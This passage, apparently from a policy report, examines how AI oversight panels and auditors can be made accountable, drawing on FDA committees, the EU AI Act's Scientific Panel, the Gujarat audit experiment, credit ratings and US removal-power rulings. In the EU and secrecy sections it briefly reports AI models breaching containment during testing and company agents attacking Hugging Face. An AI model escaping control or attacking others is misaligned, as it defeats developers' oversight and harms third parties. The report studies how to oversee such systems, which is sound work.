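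The review of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, tested most of these tools. In November 2020 the committee considered whether one positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The following June the FDA approved the drug under an accelerated procedure, on a ground the committee had not debated: the drug removed a protein from the brain that the agency thought reasonably likely to be linked to patients' decline. Three members resigned in protest, and in 2022 the staff of two House committees reported that the approval was "rife with irregularities". The approval stood, but Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had by then limited payment mostly to patients in clinical trials, and the manufacturer later abandoned the drug. Medicare's officials and Congress had a clear record to work from because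 the committee had voted in public.

An agency can also avoid disagreement by not asking for advice. A 2007 law requires the FDA to consult a committee before it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, or to explain in its decision letter why it did not. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 a year in 2020 and 2021. Legislators who want an AI panel's view on every frontier model should require consultation and not accept an explanation in its place, because an agency can usually find a reason to skip it.

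### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Both the reactor committee and the FDA's committees work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which covers most groups that a federal agency sets up or uses to obtain collective advice. Before a committee meets, the agency must file a charter that lists the committee's purpose, the official it reports to, its expected cost and how often it will meet. Most charters lapse after two years unless the agency renews them, so the agency must periodically decide whether the committee is still worth having.

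The agency must announce meetings, normally at least 15 days ahead, and let the public attend and submit statements. A federal official must be present and can adjourn the meeting. The committee keeps detailed minutes, and anyone may inspect its reports, drafts and working papers unless an exemption in the freedom of information law applies. An agency head can close all or part of a meeting, for example to protect trade secrets or classified information, but must give the reasons in writing. The act requires a response only to committees that advise the President. Within a year of such a committee's public report, the President must tell Congress what he proposes to do or why he will do nothing.

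Courts can enforce the Federal Advisory Committee Act, but only to a limited extent. In 1994 an appeals court upheld an order barring the Fish and Wildlife Service from relying on a panel's report about the Alabama sturgeon, because the service had not followed the act when it convened the panel. The ruling did not address the biology, and six years later the service listed the fish as endangered.

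The act's exemptions are broad enough that an AI panel could be exempt. The act does not apply to a group made up entirely of federal employees, or to committees of the CIA and the Federal Reserve. The Director of National Intelligence can exempt others for national security reasons, and the Secretary of Homeland Security has a separate power to exempt committees, which the department used for its Cyber Safety Review Board. That board still chose to publish its reports, including a severe one about Microsoft in 2024. A subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee generally need not meet in public, so members can settle a question in private and adopt the result in an open session. Courts have held that the act did not cover a panel that a private contractor selected and managed for an agency. A law that creates an AI panel would have to state that the act applies, wherever in government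 the panel sits.

### From an alert by the EU's panel to a measure

The EU's Scientific Panel has a more formal way of getting an answer. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or thinks a model meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

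Suppose some members suspect that a model on sale in Europe is helping criminals break into hospital computers. They may start preparing an alert without the Commission's permission. If they need the developer's documents, at least 20 of the 60 members must authorise a request. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and it must give the panel its reasons if it refuses. If it agrees and the Commission obtains the documents, only the member leading the work and two contributors may read them. At least 31 members must then vote for the alert, and most of them may have to rely on their three colleagues' account of the evidence.

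The AI Office has another two weeks to process the alert once it is complete. If the office asks for more information, the alert is not complete until that information arrives. The office then either closes the alert or, after informing the board of national representatives, uses the Commission's powers. These include demanding information, evaluating the model and requiring the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A panel member and two contributors advise the Commission on the measures.

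The European Commission's implementing regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel documents, but the article on handling alerts does not require reasons when the office closes an alert, which is where they matter most. The regulation requires publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations, and this may include alerts, since issuing alerts is one of the panel's tasks. But it allows exceptions for business secrets and for the "strategic interests of the Union", a phrase broad enough to justify withholding material that is merely embarrassing. It does not mention dissenting opinions. The panel's rules of procedure could provide for them, but the members need the agreement of their secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run. A member who thinks the office wrongly closed an alert cannot publish the confidential evidence without risking dismissal.

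Requiring the AI Office to explain its response, as US agencies must after a recommendation from the accident investigators at the NTSB, would close most of this gap. The Office could publish its reasons within, say, 90 days, leaving out any details that criminals could use.

### The special meeting of 9 October 2026

In its first months, on 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The Commission has published the subjects: incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build better AI systems. On the same day, Virkkunen told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced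 AI* (2026). Voters cannot tell from the published list whether the experts agreed with her.

Members then helped the AI Office question OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which a model had breached containment, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had since changed, according to the European Commission. The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time, and discussed the scope of its early work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The Commission's account of that meeting mentions no qualified alert. The chair and vice-chair had also taken part in an Advisory Forum meeting a week earlier, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

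It is uncertain whether an alert would have led to action. The models escaped while the companies were testing them, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes doubts about whether the Act covers such cases. Legal experts who spoke to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also questioned how far the Commission's powers extend. If the AI Office closes an alert because the law does not cover a company's internal tests, the European Parliament will need to know why, since it could help change the law.

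### When the evidence is secret

In July 2026 Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately told them about the incidents before these became public, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. By November Virkkunen was less satisfied. She told reporters that the companies had filed reports but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

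A panel still has to keep some information secret, such as trade secrets, classified intelligence or a working method for defeating a model's safeguards, and each needs different treatment. Developers will be tempted to claim that releasing any of it would be dangerous. A company that wants a favourable vote from an FDA panel generally has to let the agency publish much of its unpublished trial data beforehand. An AI panel could require the same for test results, which reveal much less than the model's weights.

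When information is too dangerous to publish, the usual answer is to let a few legislators see it, because officials cannot safely discuss it in an ordinary public hearing. In September 2026, for example, a House of Commons committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with the government's AI Security Institute, to give evidence. UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether safety tests before release should be mandatory. MPs can usefully ask that in public, but an official could not safely explain in the same hearing how a particular safeguard failed. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a separate committee of MPs and peers, can see classified material.

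Security clearance does not give legislators the expertise to judge what they read. In 2003, after a secret briefing on a surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that "I am neither a technician nor an attorney". The briefing rules barred him from consulting his staff or outside lawyers, so he felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. His letter did not become public for more than two years. Legislators overseeing an AI panel would need their own cleared technical staff and the right to question dissenting members as well as the chair. They would also need a way to force an open debate, because they can do little for voters about a scandal they are not allowed to mention.

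Delaying publication works for information that will stop being dangerous. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details even if the company has not finished. A panel could do the same with a method for defeating safeguards if the developer can block it. The letter reported by Report, signed by about 400 scientists including Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international registry of serious security incidents that should "eventually" be made public. The proposal needs a deadline, because without one a company or government could postpone publication indefinitely. Delay does not help with instructions for making a pathogen, which will be as dangerous in ten years as they are now.

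The public can have only a summary of those, and its value depends on who writes it. Since 2015 American law has required the government to review significant opinions of the secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance, and to release as much as it can. If it has to withhold an opinion entirely, it must publish an unclassified summary of the legal reasoning. The government may therefore be summarising a case it won. An AI panel should write its own summaries. A security official should be allowed to remove dangerous details, but should have to list each removal for the cleared legislators.

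A panel can publish a useful summary of its findings without revealing dangerous details. In September 2026, the UN's scientific panel published a brief on the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen later, and does not predict a severe loss of control. It also warns that this uncertainty is no evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Governments don't have to respond to the brief, but critics can dispute it. A national panel could similarly publish how many times it tried to bypass a model's safeguards, how many attempts succeeded, the legal limit and how each member voted, while keeping the prompts secret.

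## Influence by the companies being judged

A panel can publish its votes and reasons and still rely on evidence that a developer has shaped. Developers can influence assessors by paying them, deciding what they see, offering jobs to their staff, and switching to a competing assessor. Auditors, credit raters and medical certifiers have faced these pressures for decades, and researchers have measured some of the damage.

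### Paying the auditor

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a scheme that a court ordered in 1996, the more polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they chose and paid. The scheme had safeguards on paper: the state regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But auditors still competed hard on price. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, well below the usual cost of visiting three times and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

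In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one.

In the new system the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000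 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment the colleges also checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. In 29 per cent of cases the auditor had falsely reported that the plant met the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously low result. Under the new system false reports of compliance were 80 per cent less common, and auditors reported pollution levels 50 to 70 per cent higher.

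Plants under the new system then polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower in a survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants where a common fund paid them. The old payment arrangements had therefore produced much of the dishonesty. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that each would be weak alone. Higher pay would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor unless somebody checked the readings, and checks would achieve little if a reputation for leniency still won clients.

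The regulator adopted random assignment and repeat checks in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, later examined the audits of 26 power stations, refineries and other plants. Only six of the audits had estimated the plant's total emissions into the air, and five of those had miscalculated them. The public could not see the audits. The state had abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018, although the number of permits it had granted had more than tripled in twelve years. The Comptroller did not test whether auditors were lying, so these findings don't contradict the experiment. But honest audits are of limited use to an agency without the staff to act on them, and the same would be true of CAISI, the small US office that tests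 AI models.

AI evaluators also sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan called this a possible conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Many assessors are small, and according to an article in Tech Policy Press, this puts them at risk of becoming financially dependent on the developers. METR refuses payment from developers for its evaluations, but donations are unlikely to support a whole industry.

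Pooled pay and random assignment would suit AI well enough. Repeat checks would be easier in one way, because two laboratories can run the same test on identical copies of a model, while a chimney's output changes from day to day. With only a few frontier models a year, a regulator could check every audit instead of a fifth of them. But Gujarat's auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants, whereas an AI evaluator also chooses what to look for. An evaluator who wants to please a developer can pick easy tests and report the results truthfully, and a second team that reruns those tests will confirm the results. The checkers would therefore need to design some tests of their own.

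### Ties to one company and ties to several

Members of advisory panels don't usually take a fee from the company whose product they are judging, but many have consulted for it, owned its shares or received research funding from it. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) examined whether such ties were associated with favourable votes on medicines, using 15 years of records from the FDA's drug committees that covered almost 16,000 votes and the declared interests of 1,379 members.

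"Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees", a 2014 study by Genevieve Pham-Kanter, found that members whose only financial ties were to the company sponsoring the drug voted in its favour about 63 per cent of the time, against about 52 per cent for the average member. The figure was about 84 per cent for members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no such bias, perhaps because they had little to gain from pleasing any one company, or because several companies had hired them for their knowledge of the field. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike" and warned that simply counting ties would exclude good members along with bad ones.

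The votes don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because a company may hire people who already like its drug. The effect on the result may also be small. If one member of a committee of twelve is 11 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the sponsor gains about a tenth of a vote on average. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports on research that found little effect on the outcome of votes. A minister who could appoint four or five such members would have more influence on the result than these averages suggest.

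The EU's ban on contracts between AI panel members and providers applies equally to one contract and to six. Pham-Kanter's result suggests worrying more about a researcher who has advised only Google than about one who has tested models for five developers. But AI differs from medicine in one relevant way. A drug company often benefits when a rival's drug fails, so ties to several companies pull a member in different directions. AI developers compete too, but all of them might prefer a lenient standard, and a member with ties to all five would then have more reason to support it than a member with ties to one. Multiple ties are therefore more reassuring on a panel that judges one company's model than on one that writes the standards for every company.

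Reserving seats for the public does not remove company influence. Some of the patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees are active in advocacy groups that drug companies help fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) note in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to these representatives' conflicts of interest than to the scientists'. A legislature that gives civil society seats on an AI panel should ask who funds the organisations that fill them.

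### Competing for clients

An assessor that turns a product down may lose the client to a competitor that will pass it. Investors used to buy credit ratings, but since the 1970s the banks and companies that issue bonds have paid for most of them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and needed top ratings to sell them to cautious buyers. Scholl writes that if an employee at one agency thought a bundle didn't deserve the rating, the bank went to a more compliant agency. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. The agency later downgraded 83 per cent of them.

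The downgrades alone don't prove that fees corrupted the ratings, since the agencies had also failed to foresee a nationwide fall in house prices. Duflo and colleagues cite two comparisons that give better evidence. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex loan bundles more accurately than the colleagues who dealt with clients. In the other, an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors rated the same companies, and their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied competition between agencies and found that as Fitch, the third-largest, gained market share, the ratings of the two larger agencies rose and became worse at predicting defaults.

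This evidence weighs against the licensed private verifiers that Fathom promotes. Supporters expect competition to improve the science of testing, and they can reply that government would withdraw a lax verifier's licence. But Scholl points out that the rating agencies were also certified by government, and that their penalties came years late and were never large enough to threaten them. An AI verifier could likewise collect fees for a long time before a disaster exposed a bad certificate.

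Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. In the second year in Gujarat, auditors could earn more by being accurate, which suggests a way to keep some of that competition. A government could pay AI verifiers extra for finding flaws that others had missed. Persuading legislators may be harder. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to securities, but the final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea first, and the SEC never introduced such a system.

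### Controlling what the assessor sees

Even an assessor that isn't trying to please its client can approve a bad product if the client controls the evidence. In the EU, the manufacturer of a medical device chooses and pays the notified body that certifies the device. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel.

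TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance. It did not examine the implants or PIP's business records, and PIP's founder told police that staff hid the evidence before inspectors came. The fraud ended in March 2010, when French government inspectors visited the factory after reports of ruptured implants. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

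TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it. A certifier could miss the fraud without being lenient if it checked only what the client showed it. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or to examine devices, although they had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. New EU legislation that year required unannounced audits at least once every five years, but it still lets the manufacturer choose and pay the certifier.

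AI developers usually run their models on their own servers, so evaluators see only what the company allows. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that access typically depends on individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely learns. Developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and how much of it becomes public. They can benefit from this without falsifying anything. Boeing kept its worst simulator result for MCAS from the FAA, and an AI developer could similarly grant access to a model but withhold its own most worrying test results.

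University researchers also have limited independence from AI companies. Companies own nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and academics often rely on partnerships with them to run experiments, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). She argues that this dependence influences which questions researchers ask.

Evaluators also learn from a company's employees, who will tell them less if they fear dismissal. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Congress gave aircraft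 manufacturers' delegates a protected right to speak to the FAA in 2020, and a law on AI audits could protect conversations with an authorised evaluator in the same way.

### Jobs before and after

Hatheway reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. A panel member or auditor who wants a better-paid job will often be hoping to work for one of the companies under review. Those companies can influence her without offering her a job, because she can guess what would make an offer less likely.

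Researchers disagree about how much the prospect of an industry job biases evaluators. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit analysts tended to inflate the ratings of companies that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found nearly the reverse among SEC lawyers. Those who left for law firms that defend clients against the SEC had, on average, been tougher in their government work, perhaps because a record of toughness made them more valuable. An AI evaluator could build a career by finding flaws that impress developers or by being easy to work with.

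Panel members can also be rewarded later without changing jobs. A 2018 investigation by the journal Science tracked payments to 107 doctors who had voted on FDA drug committees. In the few years after their votes, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of the drugs they had reviewed or from competitors, and 26 of those received more than $100,000. The investigation could not show that anyone had voted with later payments in mind. But the FDA checks for conflicts before a meeting, so it cannot screen for payments offered afterward.

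California's 12-month rule in AB 1405 covers people who move from a developer to an auditor. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so that auditors would also have to wait before joining a company they had audited. If analysts' behaviour is a guide, the waiting period after the audit matters more, but it is also harder to impose on people whose skills go out of date quickly.

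### A regulator that its industry pays for

An industry can also fund its regulator collectively, as American stockbrokers do through FINRA, the model for Hassabis's AI standards body. FINRA's board has 22 seats: 11 for public members without significant ties to the industry, 10 for industry members and one for the chief executive. Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry members, with seats reserved for small, medium and large firms so that the largest cannot take them all. The board appoints the public members, and no elected politician votes on them. FINRA is accountable to voters through the SEC, which must approve most of FINRA's rules, can overturn its disciplinary decisions and can remove a board member for cause.

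FINRA fines firms and bars brokers every year, and it publishes brokers' disciplinary histories online. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in those records that about 7 per cent of financial advisers had a history of misconduct. Of the advisers who lost their jobs over it, 44 per cent found another in the industry within a year. FINRA has also missed large frauds. In 2009, a committee of its own board reported that at least five sources had given it credible warnings between 2003 and 2005 about Allen Stanford's investment fraud, which continued until 2009 and cost investors billions of dollars. Industry funding can't fully explain these failures, because the SEC, a government agency, missed Bernard Madoff's larger fraud despite detailed tips.

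FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, and the law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join, so no single firm could do it much harm by leaving. An AI body funded mainly by about five frontier developers might lose a fifth of its income if one left, so it could be strict only if membership were compulsory. It would also need a public agency to oversee it. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, and a private body that kept an AI model off the market would invite the same challenge.

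### The auditors that AI companies are hiring

The White House accord of September 2026 leaves the choice of auditor to the developer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, its signatories promised four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team that checks that they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

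CNA (2026) reported that officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

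Under this timetable, auditors start work up to a month before their clients have to settle the standards for the audit. The clients write those standards themselves and receive the reports. Financial auditors also report to a committee of the client's board, but they work to outside standards, and since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, has inspected their work. The accord has no equivalent. It does at least create a record inside the company, which will make it hard for directors who have read a damning audit to claim later that they were not told.

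Illinois's audit law, SB 315, is legally binding, unlike the accord, but Gujarat's experience suggests that requiring audits is not enough to make them honest. Plants there risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity if they failed to submit an audit, and auditors still filed false reports. A legal duty to be audited guarantees auditors some business, but it protects their independence only if the law also stops developers from choosing their auditors or has someone check the auditors' work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". That could happen if a company used a friendly audit as a defence in court.

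Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded the non-profit AVERI to promote outside audits of AI companies (Fortune 2026). In a paper, he and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show people who can't see the evidence how good an audit is. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust. Brundage and his colleagues recommend level 1, the best of current practice, as the minimum for frontier AI. Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information and covers the whole company, and they say the most advanced developers should reach it soon. At level 4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet.

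Such a label would have helped PIP's patients, or at least their surgeons, by showing that the certifier had relied on the manufacturer's own account. It would not have made the certifier investigate more thoroughly. To encourage that, the paper recommends standard contract terms to prevent shopping for auditors, disclosure of financial relationships, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting board, with government-approved standards. It calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors but doesn't settle on one. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations would gain from a larger market for audits, though the proposed rules would also bind them.

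*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, is the proposal closest to the Gujarat system. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job, so developers would neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly. The plan's main weakness is that the fees are opt-in, so a developer with something to hide could stay out, which Gujarat's plants could not do. A statute could close this gap by requiring the audit and letting the clearinghouse pick the auditor. The Federation's four main recommendations do not include repeat checks, although the government's oversight of audit firms could include them.

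### Which remedies have the best evidence

| Remedy, strongest evidence first | Evidence | Main doubt about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled pay and repeat checks together | A randomised experiment on 473 plants, with more honest reports and lower emissions | AI evaluators choose their own tests, and there are few of them |
| Excluding people whose only ties are to the company under review | Almost 16,000 FDA votes, but no experiment | AI developers may share an interest in weak standards |
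| Unannounced visits and a right to see records | The PIP fraud, which announced visits missed for a decade | A developer can avoid writing things down |
| Cooling-off periods | Studies of analysts and lawyers that point in different directions | Expertise dates quickly |
| A public majority on an industry-funded board | FINRA's mixed record, with nothing to compare it with | Very few companies would fund the body |
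| Disclosure of ties and nothing more | A laboratory experiment in which it backfired | Few readers can judge what a tie means |

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who earned more if the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure is still worth requiring, because nobody can apply a rule about exclusive ties without it, but it is a poor substitute for such a rule.

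Developers can reasonably object that outsiders lack the expertise to judge a frontier model. If most capable researchers work for the developers, a panel that excluded everyone with industry experience might miss dangers that a former employee would spot at once. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a study of FDA committees, starts from the possibility that members with ties to industry are also more skilled.

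This is a good argument against banning every tie, but it does not apply to the remedies with the strongest evidence. The Gujarat study used the firms that already did the audits, rather than more skilled outsiders, and changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked the results. An AI clearinghouse could employ former developers' staff on the same terms and keep them away from their previous employer's models. Companies' own experts can explain a model to a panel without voting on it, as manufacturers' scientists do at FDA meetings. The shortage of evaluators is partly due to low pay. A compulsory pool could raise that pay, since frontier developers can afford far larger fees than an Indian textile plant.

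## Influence by the government in office

A government can put more pressure on an expert panel than a company can, because it appoints the members, pays for their work and can often dismiss them. It needs some of this power, since voters cannot fairly hold a minister responsible for a bad panel that the minister could do nothing about. But a minister could use the same power to dismiss a member who found a flaw in a favoured company's model.

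### Six ways to weaken a panel

Dismissal is the most visible form of government influence. In 2009 Britain's home secretary dismissed David Nutt as chair of the government's advisory council on drugs, after Nutt argued in a lecture that alcohol and tobacco do more harm than several illegal drugs. Other members resigned in protest. In 2025 the US health secretary dismissed the entire federal vaccine committee.

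Leaving seats empty can have the same effect without anyone announcing a decision. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from US federal employees, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022, and thousands of appeals piled up. Because the President nominates members and the Senate confirms them, each could blame the other for the vacancies.

A government can also cut a panel's budget. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science for about two decades. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, but the office has no money or staff.

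Gag orders leave a panel in place but keep its findings from the public. In a 2013 survey by their union, 90 per cent of Canadian federal scientists said they could not speak freely to the media about their work.

A government can most easily dissolve an expert panel when no statute requires the panel to exist. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies.

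Finally, a government can bypass a panel by not consulting it, as the FDA sometimes does with its drug committees, or by setting up a new body and taking its advice instead.

Legislators can make most of these methods harder to use. They can create the panel by statute, fund it for several years at a time, let members stay until their successors take office, and allow it to publish without permission. In the United States, protection from dismissal used to be the most important safeguard but is now the hardest to provide.

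### Trump v. Slaughter

For about ninety years, American courts let Congress protect the members of many commissions from dismissal without cause. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended that protection at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The reasoning applies to most similar commissions, and a judge has already applied it to the accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board.

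In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds for dismissal the statute allowed. Slaughter sued, relying on a unanimous 1935 Supreme Court decision that upheld the same protection for FTC commissioners. On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision six to three.

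Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote for the majority, argued that the power of dismissal makes officials accountable. The Constitution gives executive power to one elected person, who cannot carry out the laws alone and so acts through subordinates. Roberts quoted James Madison, who in 1789 described a "chain of dependence" that runs from the lowest officers to the President, and from the President to the community. If Congress shields an official from dismissal, it breaks that chain, and voters who dislike the official's decisions have nobody to punish. Under a single President, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Roberts added that an agency insulated from the President remains political because it tends to become more dependent on Congress.

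Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, accepted that responsibility to the President matters but argued that the Constitution also values continuity and impartiality. Congress and more than a dozen Presidents had balanced these values, and she thought the Court was poorly placed to overrule them. She also disputed that protected commissioners were beyond the President's influence. Presidents could name the FTC's chair, put pressure on the agency through its budget and dismiss a commissioner who performed badly. The agency's priorities had shifted under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden.

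Politicians reacted to the ruling along party lines. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Republicans said it would make government more accountable to voters, while Democrats and some former officials feared it would politicise fields such as product safety and nuclear energy.

Roberts's argument is strong in one respect, because if nobody can dismiss the members of an AI board who approve a dangerous model, voters can do little until those members' terms end. But dismissal at will is only part of what Bovens meant by accountability, which also requires officials to explain and defend their conduct. The President did not have to ask Slaughter for an explanation or give her a reason connected to her conduct. Voters judge a President once, on everything from wars to grocery prices, and a second-term President will not face them again. Few people will base their vote on why he dismissed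 an expert who said that a model's safeguards fail too often.

The two opinions also suit different parts of an AI panel's work. How much risk the public should bear is a political choice, and Roberts gives good reasons for keeping it close to an elected official, but how often a safeguard fails is a factual question. A tester whom the President can dismiss at any moment has a reason to find the result he wants, and an election would not correct the error.

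### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court protected one set of officials, the governors of the Federal Reserve. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that President Trump had tried in August 2025 to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations, which she denied, that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. By five votes to four, the Court let her stay while she fights the dismissal. It held that the governors' for-cause protection is constitutional and that the President must give them notice and a chance to answer before removing them.

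The majority relied on history, treating the Federal Reserve as the successor to two national banks. The First Congress set up the first, whose directors did not answer to the President, and the second had similar independence. The majority's test, quoted in DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), is whether the stated cause shows that a governor is unfit or only that the President wants a "more congenial" replacement. The ruling is provisional, so the President may try the removal again with proper procedure.

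An AI commission would have difficulty claiming the same exception. Majone's argument that independent bodies make promises believable beyond the next election applies to AI standards much as it does to interest rates. But the Court looked to what the founding generation had done, not to which fields most need believable promises, and that generation had no safety regulator for a comparable technology. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in the Cook case, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, so the exception could shrink as well as grow.

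The Slaughter ruling also left open whether experts below the top of an agency can be protected from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that courts had allowed Congress to protect some officials appointed by department heads, and that it is now unclear whether that protection survives or whether the President can dismiss these officials directly. Members of an AI panel might well be in this group. Even if the President could not dismiss them himself, he could dismiss a department head who refused to do it.

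### Five seats and five-year terms

Staggered terms, which end at different times, are the usual way to stop one government from replacing a whole board. Suppose an AI board has five members with five-year terms, one of which ends each 31 December, and a new President takes office in January when his predecessor's appointees hold every seat.

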